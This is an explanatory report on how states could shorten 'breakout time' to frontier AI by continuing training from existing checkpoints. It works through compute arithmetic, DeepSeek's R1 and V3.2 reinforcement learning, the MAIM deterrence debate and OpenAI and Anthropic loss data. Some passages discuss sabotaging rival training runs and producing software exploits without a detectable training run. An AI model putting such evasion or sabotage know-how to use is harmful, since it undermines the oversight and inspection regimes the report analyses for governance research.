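# Continued training of existing commercial AI models as a shortcut to frontier capability

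## How training is continued from a checkpoint, and what breakout time means

Companies train large AI models in stages and save copies of the unfinished model along the way. Anyone who has one of these copies, along with suitable chips and software, can continue training from that point without repeating the earlier work. A government could do this with the best models its own companies have trained, if it held the files and controlled data centres full of AI chips. The time it would then need to produce a frontier system, meaning one as capable as the strongest models in existence, limits how much warning other governments would get.

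### What a checkpoint contains

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that software adjusts gradually during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers from which training can resume. Developers usually save more than the weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training code. The model has 166.7 billion parameters. Its weights fill 621 GiB, but the whole checkpoint fills 1,863 GiB, three times as much. Nearly all of the difference is the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The optimizer used here, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the direction and strength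 of the correction the weight needs) and one of their squares. Everything else, such as step counters, the settings of the run and the place reached in the training data, takes up less than a tenth of a GiB.

Running a model does not require the optimizer state, so developers can save the weights separately. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an account of further training on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, reports 923 GB of files for resuming training and about 225 GB of weights alone for running the model. The difference matters if a government gets only the weights. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for saving checkpoints, resuming training without Adam's averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates. This is more an inconvenience than a barrier, because developers can rebuild the averages by restarting with small steps, and a new stage of training commonly begins with a fresh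 optimizer anyway.

Moving the checkpoint to another data centre should be manageable. A large run splits the model over hundreds of chips, and a poorly designed file format would tie the checkpoint to that split. Tao and colleagues record where each piece belongs in the whole model, so another cluster can in principle load it with a different split, though they report no test of this. The new owner also needs software that matches the model's structure exactly, and text to train on, because the checkpoint lists the training data but does not contain it.

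### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model is given text with the next word hidden, such as "Water boils at a hundred", and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the hidden word, "degrees", more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the result is a base model, which can continue text in almost any style but does not reliably follow instructions.

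Continued pretraining means pretraining an existing checkpoint further on new or better text. A developer might take a base model whose training data included little chemistry and train it on a library of chemistry journals.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of predicting text. For example, it writes several solutions to a math problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and the optimizer makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. RL is part of post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples.

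*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for training an Ai2 model with 32 billion parameters. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and took 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. The team then continued pretraining, a stage it calls midtraining, with two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, heavy on code, mathematics and question answering, and merged the results. This stage took a day and a half. Training on a further 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents took another day. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, took 56 days and cost $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip.

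### Counting the compute

Analysts measure training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, or FLOP. For pretraining they use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations. For Olmo 3's main run, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

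The word "active" matters because many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. These models contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, for instance four out of 128. The model that Tao and colleagues describe has 166.7 billion parameters but uses only 8.36 billion on any one token. Putting the total into the rule would overstate its training compute twentyfold, so the size of a model file is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

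The rule fits RL less well because the model must first generate its attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on that token takes six more. The developer may also discard many of the attempts.

### The inherited share

Let B be the compute already spent on a checkpoint when a new developer takes it over, and A the compute that the new developer adds. The inherited share of the finished model is then

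B / (B + A)

If B is nine times A, the share is 90%, and the new developer pays for a tenth of the model's training.

Suppose a state takes Olmo 3 at the end of the main pretraining run and finishes it just as Ai2 did. By the rule above, midtraining and the long-document stage add about 0.06 × 10^24 FLOP, so the state inherits 95% of the completed base model's training compute. For the reasoning model, the timetable gives days instead of FLOP, but even if post-training kept all 1,024 chips busy for nine days, the main pretraining run accounts for about 78% of the total chip time. The state would need eleven and a half days, compared with Ai2's 56. It would also need Ai2's recipe, because Ai2 spent those 56 days largely applying methods it had already worked out. Ettinger and colleagues warn that new research could have lengthened that time substantially.

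This share measures the compute saved relative to repeating the same recipe, but the saving relative to the most efficient recipe now available shrinks as the checkpoint ages. Epoch AI's *longest training run* analysis puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with a range of two to six, so each year a developer can get the same result with about a third of the compute needed a year earlier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a study of how developers might evade limits on training, uses the same threefold figure for pretraining.

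Suppose B is 90 units and A is 10. On the day the checkpoint is finished, starting from random weights would take 100 units and continuing from the checkpoint would take 10, a saving of 90%. A year later, someone with the latest methods could rebuild the base model for 30 units. A fresh start would then take 40, and the saving would fall to 75%. After two years it would be 50%. At the sixfold rate, the saving would be 60% after one year and 20% after two. These figures assume that the state knows the latest methods. A government that has its companies' files but not their researchers may not know them, which would make an old checkpoint worth more to it.

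### Breakout time and the threat of sabotage

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decides to seek a prohibited capability, to reach it from what the state is permitted or known to have. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the starting point is a stock of enriched uranium. Barnett and Scher (2025) apply it to AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They ask how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a hidden data centre, or reach a given model capability. A checkpoint shortens only the last of these times, though the other two determine how many chips the state can use for training.

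Much of the interest in breakout time comes from a proposal about deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would allow a rival to build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would sooner disable the project. They could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with weights or degrading a training run. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical strikes, and, as a last resort, threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects this response has little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard MAIM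 as the situation the great powers are already in, with or without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the threat to "destabilizing" projects. They want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and they propose inspections to tell the two apart. Civilian AI would continue, and each power would keep a growing stock of commercial checkpoints and the chips to run them. They favour compute as the measure of capability, comparing it to fissile material and citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and its score on standard tests. That correlation concerns the total compute used on each model, but a rival also needs to know how much compute a state would have to add to a model it already has.

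Barnett and Scher point out that this is stable only if states can detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than the rival can break out. Several critics doubt they can. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), object that AI development has unclear red lines and that outsiders can see little of it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that very little separates acceptable uses, such as AI that develops software on its own, from a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that a model can become considerably more capable in post-training, in ways its developers do not entirely foresee.

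Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research makes a usable red line. They say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene, and that if the line proves too late, inspections would let states agree on an earlier one. This is a fair answer for the period after AI research is fully automated. It is weaker for the period before, when a commercial model is being developed into one that can do the research by itself, because starting from a checkpoint shortens that period. An earlier red line would have to be drawn somewhere within the ordinary work of improving commercial models.

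### The simplest estimate

The most direct way to put a number on breakout time is to divide the work by the speed of the machines:

breakout time ≈ compute required / (number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves)

Chips run well below their data-sheet rate in training. Tao and colleagues got 34 to 40% of the theoretical peak in most of their runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, including 858 trillion operations per second per chip on a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 135 days, and 100,000 chips would finish it in under two weeks. These times are optimistic because the rates are the best readings from runs on at most 512 chips, and the models sent tokens to experts at random. With a learned choice of experts, as in a real model, two smaller models ran 1% and 9% slower.

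Olmo 3 allows a rough check of estimates based only on compute. At 40% of peak speed, its 1,024 H100 chips (peak rate about 990 trillion operations per second each) would have finished the main pretraining run in 30 days. The chip time Ai2 actually used, including crashes, equals 40 days on the full cluster. The finished model took 56 days, partly because the first two figures leave out the later stages and partly because only half the cluster was in use for the first nine and a half days. A compute-only estimate can therefore fall short by nearly half, even for a team with its code, data and methods ready.

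Very long estimates overstate breakout time. If the formula gives ten years, the state would do better to wait for better chips and methods and start later. If the effective compute a developer can command grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length T that must end on a fixed date starts with e^(−gT) times the resources available at that date. Its total effective compute is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, counting progress in hardware and algorithms. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also counts rising budgets and estimates about 4.5 months, with a longer limit wherever regulation slows these trends.

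Breakout time also shortens during an agreement if the number of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two powers stop advancing their AI but go on installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it cheats after two years, although the gap in capability is the same. The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Breakout time falls by only about half while compute grows sixteenfold, mainly because the model assumes that research has diminishing returns, with four times the compute only doubling its pace. The simplest formula would have cut breakout time to a sixteenth.

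The formula's numerator is also open to question. In the simplest version, it is the compute needed to train a model from scratch. A fuller estimate would subtract the compute already spent on the checkpoint and add the time needed for everything other than computation. Starting from a checkpoint affects detection and sabotage as well as the number of days. Barnett and Scher note that if dangerous capabilities require large pretraining runs, rivals could sabotage those runs relatively easily, but if a small amount of post-training on an existing model is enough, early warning could be very difficult to get.

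## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a year of successors from one base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, finished pretraining a base model in late 2024 and built its main models of the next year from it: R1 in January 2025, V3.1 in the summer and V3.2 in December. It published the cost of the base model and of R1, and much of the training recipe for V3.2, so outsiders can follow one checkpoint through a year of further training. DeepSeek was continuing its own work, with the data, code and engineers that had produced the checkpoint. For a state that continues training another company's model, DeepSeek's costs are therefore closer to a lower limit than to a forecast.

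### The base model

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have slower links between chips than the H100. The run took about 55 days, at 3.7 days per trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, it used 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

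Pretraining used 2.664 million chip-hours. Training the model to handle long documents took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million. Post-training was less than 0.2% of this, so much more of it could have been done at little added cost.

### How the reinforcement learning works

DeepSeek's next step was to apply RL directly to the V3 base model, with no worked examples to imitate. The result was R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is easiest to follow on a single problem, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints a suitable one among its examples of training data:

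Let S be the smallest possible value of √(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²), where the a's are positive numbers that add up to 17. S is a whole number for exactly one positive integer n. What is n?

Each square root can be read as the length of a sloping line. When the lines are laid end to end, their total length is shortest if they form one straight line, which gives S = √(n⁴ + 289). Factoring then shows that S is a whole number only when n = 12. The training program needs only the problem and the answer, 12.

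The model first writes a group of 16 separate attempts. Suppose that four of them end in 12 and the other twelve end in something else. A simple program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. (There is also a reward for laying out the answer properly, which cancels out if every attempt earns it.) GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

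Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Finally, the optimizer adjusts the weights to increase

average over the attempts of [min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D]

where A is the advantage and r is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Before the update, r is 1. The optimizer can increase the total by making correct attempts likelier and wrong ones less likely. The clip removes the incentive to push r outside a set range in a single round, and D is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy every 400 updates.

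GRPO rewards each attempt as a whole rather than step by step, so every token of a successful attempt becomes more likely, including any false start and the correction that followed it. This may partly explain why R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training and included more checking and backtracking, which nobody had programmed.

Comparing attempts within a group also reduces computation. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

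The arithmetic also shows that RL can make progress on a problem only if the base model already solves it some of the time. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, that attempt gets a large advantage, +3.87. If none is correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Epoch AI similarly argues in its analysis of R1 that most of the difficulty lay in having a base model as good as V3.

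### What R1 gained

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. With one attempt per problem, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each problem repeatedly and its most common answer was graded, it scored 86.7%.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, the team went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions before applying RL. They used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Then they started from the V3 base model for the third time, counting R1-Zero, fine-tuned it on the whole collection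 and finished with a second round of RL.

The scores that DeepSeek reports are as follows.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
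| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

The V3 column understates the change because it shows the finished chat model, which DeepSeek had already trained partly on the output of an early R1-type model. That is probably one reason the chat model scored 39.2% on AIME, while R1-Zero started training at 15.6%. The CNMO results ease concerns about contamination because V3's training data ended before that contest.

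The gains are largest where a program can check the answers. They are small for obscure facts and software repairs. DeepSeek attributes the small gains on repairs to having done little RL on such tasks, because testing each attempt takes so long.

### The $294,000 calculation

DeepSeek's own figure for the added training is easy to rebuild:

| Stage | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
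|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for fine-tuning | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some reports misprint the number of chips, which the paper writes as 64*8, but only 512 fits the reported hours.

The V3 base model, including the long-document stage, had taken 2.783 million chip-hours to train, so the inherited share is 2,783 / (2,783 + 147), or 95%. The 512 chips that ran the two RL stages in under 12 days would have needed about 226 days to train the base model.

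The inherited share is even higher when measured in FLOP. Epoch AI inferred from a graph of response lengths that R1-Zero's attempts averaged about 4,000 tokens. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, 5.3 million attempts come to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining. Attempts became longer late in the run, but even an average of 10,000 tokens would give only 0.5%. R1's RL would therefore add very little to the total counted under a legal cap on training FLOP. R1-Zero's chip-hours came to nearly 4% of those used for V3's pretraining, so the chips evidently did much less arithmetic per hour than in pretraining. A model writes its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently, and short attempts may have to wait for long ones to finish.

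Epoch AI's own total, estimated before DeepSeek had published its settings, was about a hundred times higher, at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It assumed 65,536 attempts per update, but the true number was 512. Its cost estimate of about $1 million was off by much less, because it also assumed the chips would run as efficiently as in pretraining.

The $294,000 covers only chip rental for the final runs and for creating data. It leaves out failed runs, salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the annotators who rewrote and checked solutions. It also leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, for which DeepSeek gives no price. The $5.576 million for V3 likewise excludes earlier research and experiments. The team also needed a large set of problems with answers that a program could check, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests and 22,000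 in science.

Preparation affects breakout time more than money does. A state that began with only the V3 weights in late 2024 would have needed far more than 12 days, because it would have had to invent the method and collect the problems. DeepSeek has since published its method, so anyone can now skip much of that work. The same checkpoint allows a faster breakout now than when it was new, although the frontier has also advanced.

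### V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek made V3.1 through continued pretraining. According to its model card, the company trained the V3 base model on about 840 billion more tokens, 630 billion in passages of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in passages of 128,000.

V3.2 changed the model's attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. In the usual design, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company replaced this design in a model it had already trained. The company added a small component that quickly scores all earlier tokens, so that full attention considers only the 2,048 most relevant ones. Engineers first froze the rest of the model and trained the new component on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention. They then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion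 tokens to adapt it to the change.

After training on nearly a trillion tokens, the altered model scored about the same as the last version of V3.1 but was much cheaper to run on long texts, which also makes RL with long attempts cheaper. The new owner of a checkpoint can therefore replace at least some parts of an old design without starting again.

Most of the improvement in ability came from RL. DeepSeek reports using more than 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If that refers to V3's pretraining, it is over 266,000 chip-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. The team trained separate specialists for mathematics, programming, search and other fields, used their output to train a single model, and then trained that model further with RL. The tasks included about 25,000 software problems, most drawn from real projects, and 50,000 search problems.

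V3.2 solved 73.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for R1, although DeepSeek tested the two with different software. Its Codeforces rating was 2386, compared with 2029 for R1. An experimental version called V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek allowed to reason at greater length, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It roughly matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models, on tests of mathematics and programming. A year-old base model had reached the frontier in these fields, but Speciale was less efficient than Gemini, using an average of 77,000 tokens on each Codeforces problem compared with Gemini's 22,000.

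By this point V3's pretraining had fallen to 82% of the total training, or a little less. Relative to that pretraining, V3.1 added about 6% in tokens, V3.2's continued pretraining another 6%, and V3.2's RL at least 10%. V3's share may be considerably lower in chip-hours, because training on long passages takes more computation per token. The V3.1 model card describes its two long-document phases as 10 and 3.3 times as long as V3's, which implies that V3's long-document stage covered about 126 billion tokens. That is under 1% of V3's pretraining tokens, but the stage used 4.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining. If the later training had used as many chip-hours per token as that stage, V3's share would be nearer 60%, though the new form of attention should have kept it above that.

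### Why V4 began again

V4 almost certainly came from a new pretraining run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (13 billion active). DeepSeek trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively, more than twice as many as V3. Training began with 4,000-token passages and ordinary attention, although V3.2 could already handle 128,000 tokens and used a newer kind of attention. This would make little sense for a model continued from V3.2. V4-Flash also represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers, while V3 uses 7,168, so V3's weights would not fit. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that V4 is DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3.

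DeepSeek does not say outright why it started again. It comes closest in the V3.2 paper, which attributes that model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" and says the company plans to scale up pretraining. The scores fit this explanation. R1's training had raised the SimpleQA score by only five points. On a revised version of that test, the V3.2 base model scored 28.3% and the V4-Pro base model 55.2%. RL on mathematics and programming trains a model on its own attempts, which are a poor source of facts it never learned. Some of V4-Pro's gain must also come from its size, because a larger model can store more facts. On one programming test, BigCodeBench, the V4-Pro base model scored lower than the V3.2 base model (59.2% against 63.9%).

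The other likely reason is efficiency. On texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2. DeepSeek achieved this by changing the attention, the connections between layers and the optimizer together. Retrofitting all of these changes to an old checkpoint would be much harder than the single replacement DeepSeek made for V3.2, and it might not work.

V4-Flash shows how quickly a checkpoint loses value. By the usual rule, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of what V3's had taken, yet its base model beat the V3.2 base model on most tests. By then, a developer without V3 could train a better base model with less compute than V3 had required. Continuing V3 took even less, only about 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP of extra pretraining for V3.1 and V3.2, but it produced a weaker base model.

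DeepSeek did reuse other parts of its earlier work for V4. It built V4's training data on top of V3's, kept nearly the same tokenizer (the scheme for dividing text into tokens), and adapted V3.2's methods for training specialists. DeepSeek has also continued to make new base models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a base model on a par with V4-Pro's that uses far fewer active parameters.

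### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

How far a state could take an old checkpoint depends partly on the unsettled question of whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

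1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,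 and found at least one sound argument for 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model already had a reasonable probability of producing the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

An important limit of the experiments is that the models were much smaller than V3 and at least some of the RL was short. One of the programming models was trained for 832 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale RL, or RL in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might give a different result.

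Nvidia's ProRL (2025) supports the other view. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on a wide mixture of tasks, resetting the reference copy along the way so that the drift penalty did not stop learning. They report that the trained model beat its starting checkpoint across a wide range of k, and that it solved some problems on which the starting checkpoint failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same side in a direct reply to Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, which could help because GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. Practice on slightly easier problems may raise the model's success rate on the hard one just above zero, and GRPO can then learn from it too. Cursor's best-of-K results for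 its Composer model are also relevant to this dispute.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It uses small models and artificial problems so that the researchers know exactly what each model has seen. RL produced real gains, measured at k = 128, when the problems were hard for the model but within reach. It did not when pretraining had already covered the problems well or when they were far beyond the model. This seems the most plausible account at present, though results from small models may not carry over to models of V3's size. It is also consistent with how DeepSeek filtered one set of artificial tasks for V3.2, keeping only those that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

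If Yue and colleagues are right, a checkpoint has a ceiling, which its owner can estimate in advance by running the model many times on the tasks of interest. To exceed that ceiling, a state would need continued pretraining or a stronger model to learn from. Where a program can check whether an answer is correct, as with a working exploit for a software flaw, the state could skip the training and run the checkpoint thousands of times, and inspectors would have no training run to detect.

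If ProRL is right, sampling the checkpoint today does not show how capable RL could make it. The limit would depend on how much RL the state can run and whether it can supply tasks of steadily rising difficulty. Estimates of breakout time would have to include an RL program of uncertain length, and an old checkpoint would remain useful for longer.

For long tasks, the difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one is smaller in practice than it sounds. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it finishes about 60% of the time. A state that wanted an AI system to carry out research or a cyberattack by itself could use the improved model but would have little use for the original, even though,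 strictly speaking, RL has added nothing that the original could never do.

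## OpenAI and Anthropic: capability gains at nearly constant pretraining loss

DeepSeek published enough about its models for outsiders to trace several of them to one checkpoint. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training recipes secret, but in late 2026 both released figures that bear on whether their models also share a base. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), gave the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, in response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), gave Anthropic's own losses, along with capability scores for both companies' models. Several models became far more capable while the loss of their base models barely changed, as one would expect if a company kept much the same base model and gave it more RL.

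### How the companies measure loss and capability

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. The published figure is an average over all N tokens of a test text, where each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

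loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it held out of training. GPT-4o's base model has a loss of 0.904 on this code, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's latest released model, the loss is 0.761 and the typical probability is about 47%. Pachocki thinks of prediction as compression, because a computer can store a well-predicted token in fewer bits. If both models split the code into the same tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra's predictions would compress it to a file 16% smaller than GPT-4o's would. Pachocki thinks RL and the other later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

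Kaplan measures capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. In its usual form, the theory predicts a model's result on a test as

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

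where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how steeply results rise with capability. Software picks the values that best fit all the known results, so a model needs to have taken only some of the tests. On an imaginary test with D = 140 and s = 0.1, a model with a capability of 127 would get 21% and a model at 149 would get 71%. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

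Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the same notes. The page warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with the public ones, because few results link the internal tests to the public data. For the models relevant here, though, the two sets of scores nearly agree. The losses and Anthropic's scores in the table come from the two companies' charts, as listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The public scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

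| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

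The losses are comparable only within each company, because the companies use different test data and tokenizers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total loss of 90, a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.60.

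### What the equal losses show

OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, 16.6 points a year, that gain would take 16 months. Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) and Kaplan both attribute much of it to RL. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but lacked the long RL on reasoning that produced o1 and o3. It scored ten points above GPT-4o and twelve below o3.

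These differences are too large to be noise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for o3 is 143.9 to 148.9, entirely above the ranges for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The Claude results are less clear. The step from 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is within the margin of error, but the lower end of the range for 3.7 is 138.1, well above the 130 for 3.5.

GPT-4o and o1 probably started from the same base model or from closely related ones, because two separate pretraining runs would seldom reach losses that agree to three decimal places. The slightly lower loss of o3 could come from some continued pretraining or from a new base model of about the same quality. Equal loss does not prove that models share a checkpoint, and the companies' charts do not show which model was built from which. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and two models that predict code equally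 well may differ on history or chemistry.

For a state that holds a checkpoint, the more useful finding is that models built on bases of the same measured quality have scored from 127 to 149. That holds even if OpenAI trained a new base each time. Neither company has published how much compute it used on RL for these models, so outsiders cannot calculate the inherited share of compute, although they can for DeepSeek's R1. The 11 months are also a poor guide to breakout time, because OpenAI was still inventing the method during that period.

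Some of the gain also comes from using more compute per answer. Reasoning models such as o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which the index allows. A state that raised an old checkpoint to o3's level would therefore pay more for each answer and need more chips to run the model at scale.

A state that started today would also have less to gain than the owner of GPT-4o had in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times faster. GPT-4o came before that jump, but companies now apply large-scale RL to all their leading models, so any leading model a state took over would already include the gain from it. The state could still benefit from the faster trend, which seems to have continued in 2026. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the score rose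 from 169.9 to 174.6, while pretraining loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248.

### Base models improve again

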